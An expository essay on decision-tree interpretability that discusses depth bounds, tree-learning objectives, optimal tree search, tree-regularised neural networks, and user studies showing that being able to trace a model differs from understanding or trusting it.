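The theorem implies that if some rate of growth in depth works for all distributions as the error ε shrinks, a constant depth works too. The best rate that holds for all distributions therefore cannot be, for example, one more level each time the error halves. For test classes with unbounded VC dimension, Bressan and colleagues prove only that the depth in the third case grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/ε. It is not known whether a constant depth is enough there.

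All three cases can arise for a classifier that predicts yes for points inside a circle of radius 1.

| Tests allowed | Where the cases can lie | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on horizontal position only | Anywhere | Not approximable |
| Any straight line | Anywhere | Approximable but not interpretable |
| Any straight line | Anywhere except a narrow ring just outside the circle | Uniformly interpretable |

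A tree that can split only on the horizontal coordinate gives the same label to the centre of the circle and a point two units above it. These points belong to different classes, so if they are the only cases and are equally common, every such tree is wrong half the time.

A tree that splits along straight lines in any direction can approximate the disk with a polygon, and more sides give a closer fit. But no fixed depth guarantees a low error, because the cases may lie very close to the circle. Suppose they are spread evenly around it, half just inside and half just outside, all within 0.0001 of the edge. A straight line can stay within this ring for only about 0.6 per cent of the circumference. A tree of depth 5 has at most 31 lines, which can separate inside from outside along at most 20 per cent of the circle. Everywhere else, half of the predictions are wrong, so the error is at least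 40 per cent. For any fixed depth, a thin enough ring brings the error close to 50 per cent.

A gap removes this difficulty. If no case lies between 1 and 1.1 units from the centre, a regular octagon fits around the disk with its corners inside the gap. A chain of eight tests, one for each side, then classifies every case correctly, whatever the distribution. If the gap is 0.01 wide, a regular polygon needs 23 sides.

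The proof that a constant depth is enough begins with trees that are only slightly better than guessing. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth d has an error of at most 1/2 − γ, for a fixed γ above zero. A majority vote among r such trees can then match the classifier to within any error ε above zero, where r depends on neither the distribution nor ε. Replacing each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, and so on through all r trees, turns the vote into a single tree of depth at most r × d.

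The theorem shows that a shallow tree exists, but not how to find it. Bressan and colleagues say they do not address how much data or computation finding it would take. The best tree may also differ for each distribution and each ε.

The constant κ can be very large. With n yes-or-no features, every classifier falls under the third case, because a tree that tests all n features is exact. The odd-count rule for 30 features is therefore uniformly interpretable, with κ = 30, although its exact tree has more than a billion leaves. Bressan and colleagues also give an explicit limit on depth, d/(2γ²) × log(1/(2ε)), which holds for any test class. If trees of depth 3 are always right at least 60 per cent of the time, the limit for an error of 1 per cent is several hundred tests.

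### Three ways to limit a tree

In practice, a learner searches for a tree that fits the training data while keeping one of the counts low. Write Err(T) for the share of training cases that tree T gets wrong, and D(T), L(T) and A(T) for its depth, number of leaves and average path length. Three common objectives are:

- a depth cap: minimise Err(T) among trees with D(T) ≤ D₀
- a leaf penalty: minimise Err(T) + λ·L(T)
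- a path-length penalty: minimise Err(T) + λ·A(T)

The user sets D₀ or λ.

These objectives can lead to three different trees for the same data. Suppose a bank has records of 100 loan applications. It approved the 19 applicants who passed all three of its checks, on income, savings and credit history. The other 81 each failed exactly one check, and 27 applicants failed each check. The records also show whether the bank had refused the applicant before. It had refused 24 of the 27 who failed each check, or 72 of the 81 in total, and none of the 19.

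| Objective | Tests in the best tree | Errors | Depth | Leaves | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth at most 2 | Earlier refusal, then one check | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.28 |
| Penalty of 0.01 per leaf | The three checks | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.19 |
| Penalty of 0.05 on average path length | Earlier refusal, then the three checks | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1.75 |

The depth cap allows only one check after the question about earlier refusals, so the tree wrongly approves six people who failed one of the other checks. Raising the cap to 3 would remove all six errors.

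Under the leaf penalty, the three checks score 0 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Asking about earlier refusals as well would add a leaf without correcting any errors. Under the path-length penalty, that question is worth asking first. It settles 72 applications immediately, which lowers the score from 0.05 × 2.19 = 0.11 to 0.05 × 1.75 = 0.09, even though the tree becomes deeper and gains a leaf.

The choice of λ can matter as much as the choice of count. If the leaf penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the best tree splits only on earlier refusals and makes nine errors.

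Some learners, such as the one in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025), combine a leaf penalty with a depth cap. Babbar and colleagues regard the number of leaves as the main measure of interpretability, partly because of the survey by Piltaver and colleagues. They also cite a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found deep trees more interpretable than shallow trees with the same number of leaves. If so, a depth cap could rule out the more interpretable trees, but it also makes the search for a good tree much easier.

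### Finding the best tree

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing an optimal decision tree is NP-complete, so no known method finds the smallest tree quickly for every dataset. Greedy learners such as CART avoid the problem by choosing one test at a time.

Under the odd-count rule, a depth-limited greedy learner can do much worse than the best tree of the same depth. Suppose the class is yes when exactly one of two features is present, and an unrelated third feature happens to agree with the class 51 per cent of the time. Each of the first two features is useless by itself, so the learner tests the third first. With a depth cap of 2, it has only one test left on each path and ends up about 51 per cent accurate, whereas a depth-2 tree that tests the first two features is always right.

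An exact search avoids such traps but takes much longer. Janota and Morgado (2020), in *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths*, turned the problem into a logical formula and used a general-purpose solver to look for a tree that classifies every training case correctly. Their program solved 519 of 754 small problems within 1,000 seconds each when it minimised depth first and then size. The best version that minimised size alone solved 473.

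On one dataset of patients recovering from surgery, the depth-first search found a tree of depth 6 with 29 nodes, while a greedy learner's tree had depth 11 and 37 nodes. The greedy tree was almost twice as deep but had only about a quarter more nodes. Janota and Morgado argue that a shallow tree is easier to interpret because following a branch takes less memory, but they call for research into whether this is true.

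Babbar and colleagues search exhaustively only where it matters most. They examined collections of near-optimal trees, many of which can be equivalent, and found that the tests near the leaves were usually ones that a greedy learner would have chosen. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore works in two stages:

1. It tries all combinations of tests for the top levels, and scores each combination as if a greedy learner would complete the tree.
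2. It keeps the best top part and replaces each greedy subtree with an optimal one.

For trees of depth 5, SPLIT searches the top two levels in this way. Its computation grows with the cube of the number of features, whereas that of a full search can grow with the fifth power. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, SPLIT took about 10 seconds and a full search took about 1,000, and their combined scores for errors and leaves differed negligibly.

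Babbar and colleagues also prove that for any depth cap, there are data on which SPLIT is almost always right while a greedy learner does little better than chance. The difference is rarely so large on real datasets. In earlier comparisons they cite, optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy trees on average, and up to ten points more accurate on some datasets. Some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from a depth cap may therefore be due to how the learner chooses tests.

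### Training a network that a short tree can imitate

Bressan and colleagues take the classifier as given and ask whether a shallow tree can imitate it. Wu and colleagues change the classifier instead. Their method, *tree regularization*, trains a neural network to make accurate predictions that a tree with short paths can reproduce. If W stands for the network's weights, the method minimises

λ·Ω(W) + the network's prediction loss,

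where Ω(W) is the average path length of a tree that imitates the network. To calculate Ω(W), a program:

1. runs the network on a set of training inputs and records its yes-or-no predictions
2. trains an ordinary decision tree to reproduce those predictions
3. removes branches that do not improve the tree's predictions on separate validation data
4. counts the tests that each input passes through in the tree, and takes the average.

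Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, makes many small changes to the weights, each in a direction that lowers the objective. It cannot use Ω(W) directly because a small change in the weights may leave the tree unchanged or suddenly produce a different one, so there is no smooth slope to follow.

Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by training a second, much smaller network to estimate Ω(W) from the weights. Its training examples are sets of weights paired with the true average path lengths of their trees. Some sets come from recent stages of the main network's training, and others are random. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can use it. They periodically retrain the small network because its old examples become less relevant as the main network changes.

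One of their tests used hourly records of patients with sepsis in intensive care. A network with 100 internal units predicted five outcomes, including whether a patient needed mechanical ventilation. The table shows how a stronger penalty affected the network's ranking accuracy for ventilation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The path lengths are averages over the trees for all five outcomes.

| Penalty λ | Average path length | Ranking accuracy, ventilation |
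|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 0.878 |
| 70 | 12.2 | 0.881 |
| 2,000 | 9.6 | 0.834 |
| 5,000 | 5.2 | 0.675 |
| 8,000 | 2.7 | 0.503 |

The network became slightly more accurate as the path length fell by a third, perhaps because the penalty kept it from fitting noise. Once the path was shorter than about ten tests, accuracy fell quickly, and at 2.7 tests the network was no better than guessing.

An ordinary decision tree scored 0.851 with an average path length of 15.2, so the network with λ = 70 did better on both measures. But the scores in the table are for the network, and a doctor working by hand would follow the tree that imitates it. In a similar experiment with a 50-unit network, the imitating tree agreed with the network on 90 per cent of test cases for ventilation and 81 per cent for death in hospital. A fair comparison with the ordinary tree would use the imitating tree's own accuracy.

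The trees were still useful for inspecting the network. A sepsis specialist found the ventilation tree sensible because its tests were about breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it, which led to hypotheses about factors missing from the data.

Wu and colleagues (2019) accept that a single small tree may lose too much accuracy. They propose dividing the cases into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical intensive care, and training the network to resemble a small tree in each. This constrains the network less while keeping each tree short. But anyone following a prediction must also work out which region the patient belongs to, so a fair count would add at least one test for that step.

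### How much accuracy does a limit cost?

A tree's error on new cases has two sources that a limit affects in opposite ways. A small tree may be unable to express the right classifier, while a large one may fit accidents of the training data. Xu, Ghosh and Tan (2026), in *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees*, measure both for the tree that fits the training data best among all trees with at most L leaves. For two-class problems with N training cases and k features, they prove that the tree's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at most

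E_L + C·√((L·log(Nk) + u)/N),

with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−u). Here E_L is the excess error of the best L-leaf tree that could exist, given unlimited data, and C is a constant that does not depend on the data.

Limiting the leaves adds error only through E_L. As L rises, E_L falls and the second term grows, so a limit can make a tree more accurate on new cases. Four times as much data halves the second term, which makes a larger tree worthwhile.

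Depth does not appear in this guarantee, and Xu and colleagues stress that they do not need to limit it. A balanced tree of depth 4 and a chain of 15 tests both have 16 leaves, so the second term is the same. Limiting depth protects against overfitting only by limiting the number of leaves.

How quickly E_L falls depends mainly on how many features matter at once. For trees that predict numbers, Xu and colleagues show that the squared error due to the limit shrinks at least as fast as L^(−2α/s). Here s is the largest number of features that matter in any one region of the data, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the outcome changes. Different features may matter in different regions without raising s. The table shows the factor by which the number of leaves must grow to make this bound ten times smaller when α = 1.

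| Features that matter in a region | Increase in leaves | Extra levels in a full tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | 1.7 |
| 2 | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 10 | 100,000 times | 16.6 |

A shallow tree can do well when each kind of case depends on one or two features, even if the data contain hundreds. It does badly when many features each contribute a little to every case. For example, suppose the outcome is the sum of ten independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tree of depth 6 can do no better than split six of the features at their midpoints, which explains 45 per cent of the variation in the outcome, whereas a linear regression with ten terms explains all of it.

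This may be why depth limits seem to matter more for predicting numbers than for predicting classes. Billa and colleagues capped ordinary trees at depth 6 and found that they ranked in the lowest of three groups on the 137 datasets with numerical outcomes. Trees did especially poorly where the relationship between the features and the outcome was close to linear. The leading method, the explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate curve for each feature and can also include pairs of features.

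On the 79 two-class datasets, the boosting machine had only a slight advantage. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank clearly, except that naive Bayes, a simple method, was usually worse. A classifier only has to put each case on the correct side of a boundary, so a shallow tree's coarse steps often do no harm. Optimal sparse trees had far fewer nodes than greedy ones and were nearly as accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train.

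That comparison included only methods meant to be interpretable, so it does not measure the loss relative to unrestricted models. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) makes such a comparison for classifiers that had to treat different groups of people similarly. Its trees, optimal for a given maximum depth, were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate on new cases than the best complex models under the same fairness limit.

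Extra levels can recover some accuracy. In Upadhya and Cohen's tests, a fifth level raised CART's accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and a sixth raised it by 1.1. But average gains can be misleading for datasets like the odd-count rule, where accuracy stays flat until the tree is deep enough and then jumps.

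## Does being able to trace a model mean understanding it?

A person can trace a model without error and still not know how it treats other cases, why it contains the tests it does, or when it will be wrong. A hypothetical example is a tree of depth 2 that screens people for early dementia, partly with a memory exercise in which they hear an address and try to recall it a few minutes later.

- If the person makes fewer than two mistakes in the address, predict "healthy".
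- Otherwise, ask for today's date. If the person knows it, predict "impaired". If not, predict "healthy".

Anyone can trace this tree in seconds, but it classifies someone who forgets only the address as impaired and someone who forgets both the address and the date as healthy.

The tree includes the date test because of how the hospital collected its records. The 100 healthy people were recovering from broken hips on a ward, where most had lost track of the days. The 100 impaired people were visiting a memory clinic with a large calendar on the wall. The table shows how the tree performs on those records and on 200 people at a family doctor's surgery with no calendar.

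| Group | Fewer than two mistakes | Two or more, knows the date | Two or more, does not know it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, healthy | 70 | 3 | 27 | 97 |
| Records, impaired | 10 | 81 | 9 | 81 |
| Surgery, healthy | 70 | 27 | 3 | 73 |
| Surgery, impaired | 10 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The tree correctly classifies 89 per cent of the people in the records but only 52 per cent of those at the surgery, where it misses 70 of the 100 impaired people. With the address test alone, it would correctly classify 80 per cent in both places.

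Tracing answers only one of the questions a doctor might have about this tree.

| Question | What a reader needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| What does it predict for this person? | The tree and the person's answers |
| Whom does it classify as impaired? | All the leaves, read together |
| Why does it ask about the date? | The records, and how the hospital collected them |
| When will it be wrong? | Results for new people, and how they differ from the old ones |

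A doctor who saw the tree would probably object to the date test at once, because it points the wrong way. A misleading test that looks sensible is harder to catch. Suppose the second question were whether a family doctor had referred the person. This question would separate the clinic's patients from the ward's just as well, and a reader might easily accept a referral as a sign of dementia.

### Rules that contradict what doctors know

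The date test comes from a real rule. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) trained rule learners on the records of people who had taken two common screening tests for dementia. The first rule in one of the resulting lists classifies people as normal if they have more than five years of education and know neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

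This list was typical. The lists from Pazzani and colleagues' best learner averaged 4.65 tests, of which 2.13 went against medical expectation, for instance by treating a wrong answer as a sign of health. When they barred the learner from using such tests, the new lists were slightly shorter, averaging 4.30 tests, and just as accurate (90.7 per cent, compared with 90.6).

They also tried the opposite restriction, forcing the tests to point the wrong way, so that greater age counted as a sign of health. The lists were still 88.1 per cent accurate. Someone who knew only a list's accuracy and length could hardly have told whether its tests made medical sense.

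Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why a learner picks such tests. It chooses the later tests in a rule from the few cases that still fit, and coincidences are common in small samples. Several tests may also look equally good, and the learner has no basis for choosing the one a doctor would prefer. In an earlier study, Murphy and Pazzani used a computer to find every tree that fitted a set of 20 examples. There were more than 25,000, including an average of 20 with five tests or fewer. Tracing one of those small trees shows what it predicts, but not that about 19 other small trees fit the same data.

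Two neurologists then rated 32 of the lists from 0 to 10 on how willing they would be to follow them when screening patients. Half of these lists had been learned with the restriction against unexpected tests. One neurologist had worked on the project for about a year, and the other did not know its aim.

| | Neurologist on the project | Outside neurologist |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, unrestricted lists | 3.25 | 0.25 |
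| Average rating, restricted lists | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and unexpected tests | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation between rating and number of tests | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Unexpected tests mattered more to both doctors than length did. But all the lists were short, so length had little chance to matter, and two doctors are a very small sample. The outside neurologist gave even the restricted lists, which were short, accurate and free of tests that pointed the wrong way, an average rating of only 2.38 out of 10.

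A 2001 follow-up, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, added a second set of records, on the risk of intellectual disability. The restricted rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them. The problem persists with newer methods. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) warns that a model may predict better survival at a later stage of cancer, with everything else equal. For prostate cancer models, it uses much the same remedy as the 1997 work, surveying clinicians about what they expect and building their answers into the model as constraints.

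An unexpected test can also be a discovery, or at least reflect a real pattern, such as the lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma. Pazzani and colleagues would have tolerated the odd tests if accuracy had depended on them, but in their study it did not.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

If seeing how a model works helps people understand it, it should also help them notice when the model goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which predicts a price as a weighted sum of the apartment's features.

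The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight that participants could see, and its workings were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the versions gave the same predictions for nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, but people who could see the eight-feature model did worse than those whose model was hidden. Seeing a model therefore doesn't necessarily enable people to simulate it.

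Being able to simulate the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people given the visible two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people given the hidden eight-feature model. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted their model's predictions.

The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the model's figure for bathrooms on the screen corrected the inflated price less than people who could not. The researchers also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a visible model made larger errors about its sale price than people with a hidden model, and people with no model made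 the smallest errors.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of a visible model on correcting the big mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical US levels | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

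Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the visible numbers may have distracted people from the apartment itself, or that people who could simulate the model may have become attached to the high price they had just worked out. The fourth experiment supports the distraction explanation, because the effect still appeared when people no longer had to guess the model's prediction. The effect disappeared when a warning drew attention to the odd mix of rooms.

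None of these models was a tree, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list trees among the models that still need testing. A short path might distract people less than a column of figures. But a tree that tested only bathrooms and floor area would also ignore the number of bedrooms, and nothing on its paths would prompt a reader to check it. The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and auditors looking for faults might have benefited more from seeing the model.

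### Do people prefer shorter rules?

It would still be a point in favour of small models if people found them more convincing. On the whole, the evidence does not show this. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, separate three properties that researchers often run together:

- A model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
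- It is more *justifiable* if it conflicts less with what the user already knows.
- It is more *plausible* if the user is more likely to accept it.

Their example of the difference is a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. As a tree, the rule has depth 1, so anyone could apply it perfectly, even though they shouldn't believe it.

They tested plausibility by showing people pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases. For example, one rule identified edible mushrooms by their odour alone, while another listed gill size, stalk surface, number of rings and spore colour. 258 people made 1,002 judgments about 158 pairs. The table gives the correlation between a rule's extra length and people's preference for it. A positive correlation means they preferred longer rules.

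| Subject | Pairs | Correlation | Correlation after a check on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 0.05 | – |
| Films | 32 | −0.01 | – |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and had no significant preference for traffic accidents or films. Nowhere did they prefer shorter ones.

Part of this preference for longer rules came from misreading "and". An extra condition can only narrow the group that a rule covers, but people may read "and" as adding another group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment for mushrooms and cities with a quiz that screened out people who misread the word. The preference vanished for cities but survived for mushrooms. However, the quiz was hard enough that the share of people who failed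 it rose from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms and from 11 to 31 per cent for cities, so the second group may have differed from the first in other ways besides how they understood "and".

A longer rule may also tell people more. A trunk is enough to distinguish an elephant from other animals, but someone who wants to know what elephants are like would rather hear about the tusks, big ears and thick grey skin as well. Trimming a path to a sufficient reason could therefore make an explanation less convincing, even though the prediction needs nothing else.

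Other studies had similar findings. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite 1993 work by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a tree learner's rules as too short and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every attribute. They also report that the students surveyed by Allahyari and Lavesson found larger models more understandable on a dataset about labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know something about. The students found smaller models more understandable on a dataset about contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about.

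Alex Freitas's 2014 review of comprehensible classifiers is a standard reference for this complaint. It compares several kinds of classifier and, according to Fürnkranz and colleagues, describes several drawbacks of using size as the only measure of interpretability. One of the most serious, which the dementia lists illustrate, is that a count of tests is the same whether the tests are sensible or absurd. This criticism is compatible with the finding by Piltaver and colleagues that people rate trees with more leaves as harder. Their survey was mostly about using and reading a tree, and people can find a tree easy to read without believing it.

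Plausibility is also a flawed measure, because people can be convinced for bad reasons. In a further experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. People preferred rules with a higher success rate but ignored the number of films. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 52 per cent of 995 films and the longer one for 53 per cent of 55 films. With only 55 films, the standard error is nearly seven percentage points, so the longer rule's advantage could easily be due to chance. The same mistake is easy to make with a deep tree, whose lowest leaves often hold few cases.

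### Predicting, approving and explaining

People can also do better with one explanation but prefer another. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) asked 231 people to predict what a simulated car would do next on a highway. Participants watched short clips and made four predictions without help, then repeated the task with the car's rules shown as a tree, a written description, a simplified and indented version of that description, or a computer program.

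When they could see the rules, people given the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people given the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people given the original text. Yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree.

The tree's advantage did not extend to participants with little experience of computer science, who predicted better with the simplified text. Before the task, everyone watched a video of a car following the same rules, but it reached the finish line in one version and crashed in the other. People who saw it finish had a better attitude towards the system, although they were no better at predicting what it would do.

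Correct predictions are a better test of understanding than approval, but they can mislead too. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues reported an experiment in which 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. Each line contained a planted peak or valley that determined its class. A heatmap highlighted part of the line as the reason for the AI's decision, but participants had to work out for themselves what to look for there. They did 20 practice rounds with the answers shown, then 20 test rounds without them.

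The researchers varied how much of the highlighted area covered the planted shape.

| Overlap with the planted shape | Average accuracy | People who named the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test rounds right, where guessing would get about 10. When the researchers asked those 23 what pattern the AI used, 12 named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else, and two reported no pattern. The 11 who didn't name the peaks and valleys are too many to attribute to luck, because someone guessing would score that well only about once in 170 attempts.

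Baer and colleagues suggest that the people who named the wrong pattern may have learned to link a shape with a class without realising that this was the AI's rule, or may have known the rule but struggled to describe a squiggle in words. Naming the rule was the stronger sign of understanding, since 12 of the 14 people who named it with perfect heatmaps also predicted well. People's own sense that they understood was a poor sign. In the group with the worst heatmaps, where accuracy was close to guessing, 37 per cent still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

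A tree avoids this problem because someone who traces a path can read every test on it. But Baer and colleagues raise another problem that does apply to trees. Their simulated AI was always right, so an accurate explanation of the AI was also an accurate account of the task. A real model can be wrong, so an accurate explanation of it can misdescribe the task. For example, a perfect trace of the dementia tree shows exactly how the tree reached its prediction, but a trainee doctor would learn something false about dementia from it.

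### What tracing is still good for

A defender of small trees can accept all of this and reply that tracing was only meant as a minimum, as it was for Lipton. Baer and colleagues call the ability to predict an AI's decisions a "minimal requirement", and Fürnkranz and colleagues hold that people must be able to comprehend a model before they can judge whether it fits what they know. On this view, a low depth shows that a tree has passed the first check, but it still needs further ones.

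That is a fair but modest defence of depth. It gives no reason to think that readers understand a tree of depth 3 better than a tree of depth 5 if they can trace both.

The stronger reply is that people can check and contest a model they can trace. Suppose the dementia tree classifies a woman as healthy, and her daughter disagrees. The daughter can follow the path to check whether the clinic recorded her mother's answers correctly. She can also see that the tree would have classified her mother as impaired if her mother had known the date, which is a good reason to ask for a second opinion. With a hidden model, she would see only the prediction.

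Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make a similar point in favour of visible models, although seeing the model did not help their participants price apartments. The researchers could design the apartment with three bathrooms because they had read the model and seen that it would overvalue bathrooms. Finding such a case with a hidden model would have taken much more work. They also note that policy makers may want to confirm that a model used in court does not rely on race or a stand-in for it.

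This suggests that how people use a traceable model matters as much as its size. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose warning users about unusual cases, asking for their judgment before they see the model's, and showing how the model works only when they want to see it. Their fourth experiment supports the warnings. Their third is consistent with a benefit from asking for people's judgment first, though it did not test that step separately.

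Contesting a prediction also requires knowledge from outside the tree. The daughter can object to the date test because she knows that forgetting the date is a bad sign. If the tree had tested for a family doctor's referral instead, she could trace the path, confirm every answer and find nothing to object to. To discover the fault in the referral test, someone would have to try the tree on people who came from neither the ward nor the clinic, and later find out which of them had dementia.
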